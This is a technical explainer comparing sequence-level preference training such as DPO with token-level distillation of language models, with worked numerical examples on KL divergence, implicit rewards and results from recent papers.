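# Sequence-level preference training versus token-level distillation of language models

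## How language models are trained to imitate and to prefer

Sequence-level preference training and token-level distillation are two ways to make a language model behave like another model, usually one that is more capable or has received special instructions. In preference training, a developer trains the model to favour one of two complete responses to the same prompt. In token-level distillation, the developer records the probability the other model assigns to each possible next word at every position in a response, and trains the first model to match those probabilities.

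Developers often use both methods, or combine one of them with other kinds of training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes distillation followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method of training on preferred and rejected responses. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) places distillation between training on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO stage of the open model OLMo 3 includes 125,000 pairs in which the favoured response comes from Qwen3-32B, a large model, and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller relative. This use of preference training closely resembles distillation, because the trained model moves towards text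 supplied by a strong model. Whether it also takes on the strong model's behaviour depends on what each training loss measures.

### From tokens to responses

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, such as "learn" and "-ing". Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that every token has a probability above zero and the probabilities add up to 1. The model draws one token according to these next-token probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a special end token.

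A complete response therefore has a probability too. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y=(y_1,\dots,y_L)$ for a response of $L$ tokens, and $y_{<l}$ for the tokens before position $l$. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain, the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\pi(y_l\mid x,y_{<l}).$$

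A response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.36$. Long responses have tiny probabilities (about $4\times10^{-20}$ for two hundred tokens at 0.8 each), so practitioners use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The symbol $\pi$ stands for *policy*, a reinforcement learning term that here means a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

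### Learning from examples and from a teacher

Post-training, the work that follows a model's first pass over a vast body of text, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers, from human experts or from a strong model, and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make those answers more probable. The loss, the number that training drives down, is

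$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,y_{<l})\Big],$$

where $\mathbb E$ is an average over the dataset $\mathcal D$. The target at each position is crude. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes it as a "one-hot" distribution, with probability 1 on the token in the example and 0 on all others. If the example answer begins "You can politely", then "kindly" in the third place counts as just as wrong as "banana".

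Distillation trains a *student* model on the outputs of a *teacher* model. These can be a richer target than a single token because the teacher's full next-token distribution also ranks the alternatives, as Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. For example, "kindly" might get a probability of 0.2 and "banana" almost none.

The teacher need not be a larger model. Song and Zheng describe self-distillation, in which a version of the student acts as teacher after receiving extra text, such as a worked solution, a demonstration or feedback on an earlier attempt. A developer can do the same with a constitution, a document of principles for the model's conduct. Such a *prompted teacher* has information that the student lacks, and the student must learn to match the teacher's behavior without seeing the text.

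### Three responses, two models

Suppose a prompt allows only three responses, A, B and C, each one token long. The student gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and a prompted teacher gives them 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The student can therefore already produce C, but it rarely does. The developer wants to install C, meaning the student should learn to show this behaviour unprompted, in situations beyond the training prompts.

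The usual measure of the distance between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, define it for distributions $p$ and $q$ as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

Terms with $p(z)=0$ count as zero, and the divergence is infinite if $p$ gives any probability to something that $q$ rules out entirely. (Softmax rules nothing out, but a very small $q(z)$ can still make the sum large.) The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. It also changes when $p$ and $q$ swap places, so there are two versions. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|\pi_\theta)$, averages the log-ratio over the teacher's outputs. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)$, averages it over the student's. With natural logarithms, the example gives:

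| Response | Student | Teacher | Part of forward KL | Part of reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Forward KL is large here because the teacher produces C fifty times as often as the student. C adds little to reverse KL because the student almost never produces it, and nearly the whole total comes from the student's excess of A. Both divergences reach zero when the student matches the teacher's probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. They differ in which errors weigh most during training, and in where a student ends up if it cannot match the teacher exactly. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard description: forward KL makes a student spread its probability over everything the teacher might produce, while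 reverse KL lets it concentrate on one likely output.

Zeng and colleagues show that minimising the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on an expert's answers has the same solution as minimising the forward KL from the expert to the model. If the teacher in the example writes the answers, the student's average loss starts at 2.75, of which 1.72 is the forward KL and 1.03 is the teacher's entropy. The entropy measures how unpredictable the teacher's choices are, and no student can remove it. With enough answers sampled from the teacher, SFT therefore leads the student to the teacher's probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, even though each example has a one-hot target.

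### Whose responses the training uses

Training data are *on-policy* when they consist of responses sampled from the current student. Responses from humans, the teacher or an earlier version of the student are *off-policy*. Song and Zheng distinguish off-policy data from *offline* training, which means learning from a fixed collection. A student's responses are on-policy when it writes them but become off-policy as training changes it. Having the teacher score them again does not make them on-policy, because the text still comes from the earlier student.

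The distinction matters because a model in use continues from its own text. A student trained only on the teacher's text has not learned how to continue after a mistake that the teacher would not have made. In the worst case, according to a result from imitation learning, a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's path can increase the learner's total error over $T$ steps by an amount of order $\epsilon T^2$. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each step. This method has a drawback when the wanted behaviour is rare. The student in the example writes C in about one of every hundred responses, so its own text contains hardly any instances of C, although a teacher that reports its full distribution still supplies a probability for C every time.

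The source of the training text and the divergence to minimise are separate choices. For example, a developer can let the student write a response and then compute the forward KL at each position, averaging over the teacher's next-token distribution.

### Distilling whole responses

The idea of distilling complete outputs comes from machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) observed that ordinary training on examples has the same loss at the word level and the sentence level, because the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. They argued that the two losses differ when the target is a teacher's distribution. Their word-level distillation trained the student to match the teacher's next-word probabilities at each position of a human translation. In sequence-level distillation, the student must match the teacher's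 distribution over entire translations, which involves a sum over exponentially many sentences.

Kim and Rush replaced this distribution with a single sentence. They trained a teacher and used beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial sentences as it goes, to find roughly its most probable translation of each training sentence. They then trained the student on those translations with the ordinary loss. For English-to-German translation, the teacher had 221 million parameters and the student 84 million. They scored the models on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. When each model picked its most probable word at every step, the student scored 14.7 without distillation, 15.4 with word-level distillation added and 18.9 with sequence-level distillation, while the teacher scored 17.7. The gains were smaller when every model used beam search. The student then scored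 17.6 without distillation and 19.0 with sequence-level distillation, and the teacher scored 19.5.

The student improved by concentrating on one answer. The share of probability on its top output rose from 0.9% to 16.9%, compared with 1.3% for the teacher. It also became much worse at predicting the human translations word by word, even as its own translations improved. This trade-off is worthwhile in translation, where one good answer is enough. In the A, B, C example, the same method would select C every time and push the student towards giving C with probability 1, twice the teacher's rate.

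Sampling from the teacher, which Kim and Rush mention as an alternative, would keep the proportions. It would also close most of the gap between their two levels. The KL divergence between whole-response distributions splits into token-level terms, as Di and colleagues note. For forward KL,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_T}\Big[\sum_l \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<l})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<l})\big)\Big].$$

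Matching next-token probabilities along responses the teacher sampled is therefore the same objective as matching whole responses. The two 2016 methods differed because one matched probabilities along human translations and the other used only the teacher's top-scoring translation.

### Maximising reward without drifting away

Preference training grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward function $r(x,y)$ scores a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers usually obtain this function by training a separate reward model on human comparisons between responses. They then train the policy to produce responses with a high average reward.

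Reward alone is a poor goal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under it puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used a penalty to keep the tuned model near the original, and the standard objective still has that form:

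$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen policy, often the model as SFT left it, and $\beta>0$ sets how much reward has to be on offer to justify a given departure from it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the penalty limits reward hacking, where the policy exploits flaws in the reward. The average in this KL term runs over the outputs of the policy in training, so it is the reverse direction, with the reference model in the teacher's place. (Zeng and colleagues label the same expression "forward". It is safer to check which model's outputs the average runs over than to trust the name.)

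The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the student in the example as the reference, and give C a reward of 1 and the others 0. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives C a probability of only 0.027. With $\beta=0.25$ it gives 0.36, and with $\beta=0.1$ more than 0.99. A and B keep their ratio of 0.70 to 0.29 throughout, since the reward treats them alike. The teacher's ratio is 0.20 to 0.30, so no value of $\beta$ makes this reward lead to the teacher. A reward that does lead there has to score A and B differently, and one can read it off the two models' probabilities as a log-ratio, the *implicit reward*.

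Korbak and colleagues also prove that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the policy to $\pi^*$. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore trains the policy to match a distribution that the reward and the reference model together define.

### The unit and the demand

Training a student model involves two separate choices. One is whether to score whole responses or single tokens. The other is whether to train the student to match a distribution or to widen the gap between preferred and rejected outputs. Descriptions of the field tend to conflate these choices by pairing "sequence-level" with preferences and "token-level" with distillation.

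The two kinds of training place different demands on the model even when each response is a single token, so that the sequence and the token are the same unit. Matching the teacher in the example fixes all three probabilities. A *preference pair* with C as the chosen response and A as the rejected one concerns only those two and does not specify what should happen to B. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that DPO aims only to increase the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, measured against the reference model.

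Methods exist for all four combinations:

| Unit | Match a distribution | Widen a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Sequence-level distillation | DPO |
| Single token | Token-level distillation | Token-level preference methods |

Methods described as token-level may still depend on preferences between whole responses. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied DPO at the token level, with a KL constraint at each token. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *TokenRatio* that this and similar methods still model a preference between whole responses and only spread it over the tokens. Their own method compares, at each step, the next token of the chosen response with the next token of the rejected one, each after its own prefix, but it still learns from human or machine judgments of complete responses.

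A single objective can also combine token-level and sequence-level terms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as usually giving one reward at the end of the response, while implementations spread the KL penalty over the tokens. For distillation, *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) treats the unit and the choice of divergence as independent settings. Its sequence-level loss accounts for how each token changes what comes later, which its token-level loss leaves out because it holds the student's sampling fixed while computing an update.

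Training a model to prefer some whole responses over others can also be a way to make it imitate. SPIN, a method that Zeng and colleagues present, aims to imitate fixed demonstrations by repeatedly training a model to favour them over responses that its previous version wrote. Its loss has the same form as DPO's and only widens gaps between whole responses.

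## Implicit rewards: reading a score from two models' probabilities

Under the KL-penalised objective, a reward and a reference model together determine the best policy. Conversely, given a policy and a reference model, one can find a reward for which that policy would be the best, called the implicit reward. A developer can use it to score responses without training a separate reward model, for example to decide which response in a preference pair to label as chosen. But any two language models yield such scores, whether or not one is better than the other, so it takes experiments to show that a high score means a good response.

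### From reward to policy and back

For one prompt $x$, the objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty. Both are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under a single average. In Lambert's derivation of the optimum, dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big].$$

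Because $r/\beta=\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the two terms combine into one log-ratio with $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ in the denominator. These reweighted probabilities add up to

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which need not be 1. Dividing them by $Z(x)$ produces a proper distribution, $\pi^*$, and the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\log Z(x).$$

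The policy cannot change $Z(x)$, so its optimum is $\pi^*$, the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward, where the divergence is zero. If one response's reward is $\beta$ higher than another's, $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's odds of the first against the second by $e$, or about 2.7.

Taking the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

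The log-ratio term is the implicit reward. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. DPO relies on this cancellation, since it only compares responses to the same prompt.

The two models' probabilities do not determine the cancelled constant, because adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. We can therefore use the implicit reward to rank responses to the same prompt, but not to tell whether any of them is good or whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to another. The probabilities do not determine the reward's scale either, because doubling both the reward and $\beta$ also leaves the policy unchanged.

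In the A, B, C example, with the student as the reference model, the prompted teacher as the policy and $\beta=1$, the scores are:

| Response | Student | Teacher | Teacher ÷ student | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.29 | −1.25 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 | 3.91 |

Penalised reinforcement learning on these rewards, again with $\beta=1$, would lead the student to the teacher's probabilities. The score's average over the teacher's responses is 1.72, the forward KL, and its average over the student's responses is −0.83, the negative of the reverse KL.

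The score measures how much a probability has changed, not the probability itself. *TeachBack* (2026), a paper on self-distillation, notes that a positive margin expresses a preference relative to the reference model and may not match the order of the raw probabilities. Suppose training has brought the student's probabilities for A, B and C to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. C now scores 2.71 and A scores −0.34, a margin of 3.04 in favour of C, but the student still writes A more than three times as often as C.

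### Three sources of the ratio

The most familiar pair of models is a preference-trained policy and the reference model it started from. DPO directly shapes the ratio of their probabilities, but other kinds of training also produce such a ratio. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is a special case of learning an implicit reward from demonstrations.

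Reinforcement learning supplies another pair, a model after training and its own earlier checkpoint. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, call the log-ratio between them the policy shift. If the later checkpoint is the exact optimum of the penalised objective, the policy shift equals the reward that trained it, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. (Real training stops somewhere short of the optimum, so the match is approximate.)

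Their method, Direct-OPD, uses the policy shift of a small model to train a stronger one. The stronger student writes the responses, the small model's two checkpoints score the tokens, and a KL penalty of weight $\alpha$ holds the student near its starting point $\pi_S$. In the idealised version, the optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_S(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{T,\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

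where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_{T,\text{ref}}$ are the small teacher after and before reinforcement learning. The student takes over the change in the teacher, not the teacher's final probabilities. Imagine a second student that already gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. Distilling the teacher in the table would lower its probability of C to 0.50. Applying the ratios in the table with $\alpha=1$ would raise it to 0.99.

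Feng and colleagues observed the same contrast in practice. Reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition. A 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the smaller model lowered the student's score to roughly 50%, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%.

The ratio can also come from a single model, with and without extra text in its prompt, as in the A, B, C example. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* that each token's log-ratio is then the pointwise mutual information between the token and the extra text. This standard measure of association is positive when the text makes the token more likely and negative when it makes the token less likely. It does not measure quality,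 so if the extra text is a constitution, the score rewards whatever the constitution makes more probable, including any incidental change of tone.

### Token scores and unfinished responses

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is one too:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,y_{<l})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,y_{<l})}.$$

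A single verdict on a long solution does not show which step went wrong, so a score for every token is useful, especially if it requires no step labels. There is some evidence that these scores are largest on the relevant tokens. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B under a user profile that specified mornings and under an empty one, and found that the differences concentrated on the tokens tied to the profile. The evidence from DPO training is less settled. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of token scores during a run and found limited overlap between the top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints and the top fifth at the end.

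Adding up the scores so far seems to give a running judgement of an unfinished response. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, worked out what this partial sum is. Writing $\hat r(x,y)$ for the implicit reward of a complete response,

$$\sum_{l=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,y_{<l})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,y_{<l})}=\beta\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\Big[\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)\Big].$$

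The average on the right is over the reference model's possible endings for the response. The reference model's probability of each ending cancels with the same factor in the ratio's denominator, and the policy's probabilities of all the endings add up to 1, so only the ratio for the part already written remains.

An average of exponentials gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose nine in ten endings score −1, one in ten scores 4, and $\beta=1$. The plain average is −0.5, but the partial sum is 1.76. Yuan and colleagues prove that the partial sum always lies between the average and the maximum. They count this as a strength because the average is too pessimistic when the model that writes the endings rarely solves hard problems, while the maximum is too optimistic, since one lucky ending is enough to raise it. However, an opening can have a high partial sum even if it usually turns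 out badly. The partial sum also reflects the endings that the reference model would write, and the student in training may write quite different ones.

The identity takes the scores of complete responses as given, but training determines these scores for only a few responses to each prompt. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training constrains the total score for a whole response, while developers then use the scores of its parts. If a two-token response has a total of 3, the tokens could score 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or −5 and 8, and the loss on that response would be the same. The split may therefore reflect formatting habits or other features that happen to accompany success.

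Their remedy, prefix-value learning, trains the partial sums directly. It labels every opening part of a sampled solution as correct or incorrect, according to the solution's final outcome. A correct opening sometimes precedes a wrong answer, so individual labels are noisy, but over many samples they reflect how often such an opening leads to success. Training pushes the partial sum, divided by the opening's length, above a threshold for successful solutions and below the negative of that threshold for failed ones. The change from one opening to the next is then the score of the token added.

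Gao and colleagues tested the result on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model locates errors in mathematical reasoning. With Qwen3-0.6B, prefix-value learning reached an F1 score of 39.1, against 27.8 for a DPO-trained implicit reward and 25.4 for the method of Yuan and colleagues. With Qwen3-8B the scores were closer, at 45.6, 42.4 and 42.2. In selecting the best of several complete solutions, the three methods were almost level on the larger model, at 46.8, 46.7 and 46.7. Implicit rewards that rank whole responses about equally well can therefore differ in how well they locate mistakes. However, the solutions in ProcessBench have a different format from the training data, so the unfamiliar format, rather than how the reward is split over tokens, may explain part of the older methods' deficit.

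Giving more weight to the labels for later openings helped the small model choose among complete solutions, while giving more weight to those for earlier openings helped it find errors.

### Judging whole responses

The evidence that implicit rewards measure the quality of complete responses is mixed. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, then used its implicit reward to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three other models. They scored each step and ranked solutions by their lowest-scoring step. Average accuracy was 50.4%, compared with about 39% for a single solution and 47.8% for a rival method that needs labels for individual steps. Ranking by Llama's own log-probabilities, with no further training, gave 45.8%, so some of this ability was present before DPO.

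The same DPO-trained model became much worse at solving problems itself, falling from 45.2% to 25.8%. A model can score solutions well and still generate poor ones because the score depends only on the relative change in a solution's probability. If a correct solution's probability rises from one in a billion to fifty in a billion, it scores 3.91, as C does, but the model will still practically never write it.

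Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. Both kinds used the same starting models, data and loss. After training on general chat data, they ranked pairs of responses with the following accuracy, averaged over six models:

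| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New responses of the same kind | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| The same test, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |

In a simpler experiment, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

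According to Razin and colleagues, this happens because implicit rewards depend heavily on the particular tokens in a response. Different wordings compete for probability at each position, so making "I agree" more likely can make another way of agreeing less likely. An explicit reward model's score depends on its internal representation of the response, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings.

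An implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. Their implicit model distinguished correct from incorrect routes with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, slightly better than the explicit model, but could not produce a single correct route. This is evidence against a popular alternative explanation, that implicit reward models perform poorly because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

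The third row of the table is evidence against the general claim that implicit rewards generalise worse. But after training on mathematical data, both kinds of reward were close to guessing on other subjects (0.505 for explicit and 0.517 for implicit), so the advantage in unfamiliar subjects is not consistent either.

Length can also distort the scores. A lead of 0.05 per token adds up to 1 over 20 tokens and to 10 over 200, so a long response can outscore a short one even if its content is no better. Gao and colleagues and *TeachBack* both divide the score by the number of tokens. This stops the score from growing automatically with length, but the derivation above holds for the sum, and a policy that is optimal for the summed score is generally not optimal for the averaged one.

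### What else the ratio picks up

A higher score does not always go with better performance, even though the policy shift comes from training on correct answers. Feng and colleagues trained students on responses of up to 2,000 or 6,000 tokens. The 6,000-token limit moved the student further in the direction of the teacher's shift, but the student averaged 45.6% on two years of AIME problems, compared with 48.8% under the 2,000-token limit. They suggest that text late in a long response is unlike anything the small teacher would generate, so its two checkpoints can assign very different probabilities there for no good reason.

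The fix adjusts the KL penalty during training. The penalty rises by 1% when the average score on the student's text is positive and falls by 1% when the average is negative. The adjustment also deals with the reward's scale, which is impossible to determine from the two checkpoints.

With a prompted teacher, the ratio mixes the content of the extra text with its effects on style. Shen and colleagues gave a model a correct solution and measured how this changed the probability of each token in the model's own attempts. Words such as "Given" and "holds" scored high. "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" scored low, because a model that has seen the answer has little reason to reconsider. Yet a model without the answer needs such words to search for it. Training on the ratio raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 22.7% to only 30.6%, while reinforcement learning on final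 answers raised it to 57.4%. Adding a bounded version of the ratio, with its sign reversed, to the reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 65.7%.

In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) removed the reward for correct final answers to test the reversed ratio alone, which pushes a model away from a teacher that knows the answer. It mostly changed the model's style. Qwen3-4B, which they had set to answer directly, switched to the step-by-step "thinking" mode it already had. Accuracy rose sharply but stayed below what the model achieves when a user turns that mode on. Responses then kept growing until they hit the length limit and accuracy collapsed.

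Baumann and colleagues propose comparing two copies of the model, one prompted with a correct solution and the other with an incorrect one. The score for each token is half the log-ratio of their probabilities. The unprompted model cancels out of the formula. Much of the shift towards short, confident answers also cancels, because both prompts contain a solution. How much of this stylistic shift cancels depends on how similar the two solutions are apart from correctness. Training on this score improved mathematical reasoning while response lengths stayed stable.

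Other fixes keep the prompted ratio but limit its role. *Purified OPSD* (2026) measures how much the question changes the predictions of a teacher that already has the solution, to separate reasoning the student can reuse from shortcuts that depend on seeing the answer. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) rewards the outcome of the whole response and adds a small multiple of the ratio to each token's share of that reward. The ratio adjusts the credit for individual tokens, but the response is still judged by its outcome.

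## Training on preference pairs

DPO trains a policy on preference pairs so that the policy's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response in each pair than for the rejected one. Human judges can supply the labels, but developers increasingly build pairs using only language models, either by ranking the student's responses or by pairing a teacher's response with the student's.

### The loss

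Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss from the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward and that a judge prefers the chosen response $y^+$ to the rejected response $y^-$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Instead of fitting a separate reward model to these probabilities, as in RLHF, Rafailov and colleagues substituted the implicit reward for $r$. The unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves the margin (the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, written as a single logarithm)

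$$m_\theta=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}$$

and the DPO loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big].$$

This is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier, so training doesn't need a reward model or fresh samples from the policy. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, in which case every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69.

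### What an update does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient. The first term in the inner brackets pushes the chosen response's log-probability up, and the second pushes the rejected response's down. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is a weight on the whole pair. It equals the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong order, so it shrinks as the margin grows:

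| Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

(An appendix to the DPO paper prints the weight with the sign of the margin reversed, which would make it grow. The version in the main text is correct.)

Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without the weight can make the model degenerate. A log-probability has no lower limit, so unweighted training would keep lowering the rejected response's log-probability indefinitely.

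How soon the weight shrinks depends on $\beta$ and on the length of the responses. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, a margin of 2 requires the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one to grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million. If both responses are 200 tokens long, a 5% rise in the probability of each token in the chosen response and a 5% fall for each token in the rejected one is enough.

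Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the gradient does too. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, write it out for one pair:

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\Big[\sum_k\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+_k\mid x,y^+_{<k})-\sum_k\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-_k\mid x,y^-_{<k})\Big].$$

The weight multiplies both sums, so every token in the chosen response gets the same upward weight, and every token in the rejected response gets that same weight downward, whether the token is a comma or part of the decisive step in a proof. The tokens' probabilities still change by different amounts, since a token that already has a probability of 0.99 has little room to rise.

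If the two responses begin with the same words, DPO's upward and downward pushes on those words cancel exactly. Once the responses diverge, the pushes no longer cancel, even where the words match again. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming task that calls for `max(xs)`, where the rejected response has `min(xs)`. Only the function name is wrong, but DPO also pushes down the `(xs)` after it, and everything that follows, with the same weight as `min` itself.

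### Ranking the student's own responses

The implicit reward can label pairs as well as result from them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, introduced an early method of this kind, DICE. It starts with a model that has already been through DPO on an existing set of preference pairs, and then repeats the following round:

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy.
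2. Score each response by its implicit reward, using the current policy and the reference model from its last round of DPO, and subtract a penalty for length.
3. Label the response with the highest score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected.
4. Mix the new pairs with pairs from the original dataset. Equal shares worked best in a test on one of the two models.
5. Run DPO on the mixture, with the current policy as both the starting point and the new reference model.

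The length penalty turned out to be essential. Without it, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, and each round would have taught the model to write at greater length. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked responses by

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the length in characters, and searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average difference in length closest to zero. A value of 0.023 reduced it to −21 characters.

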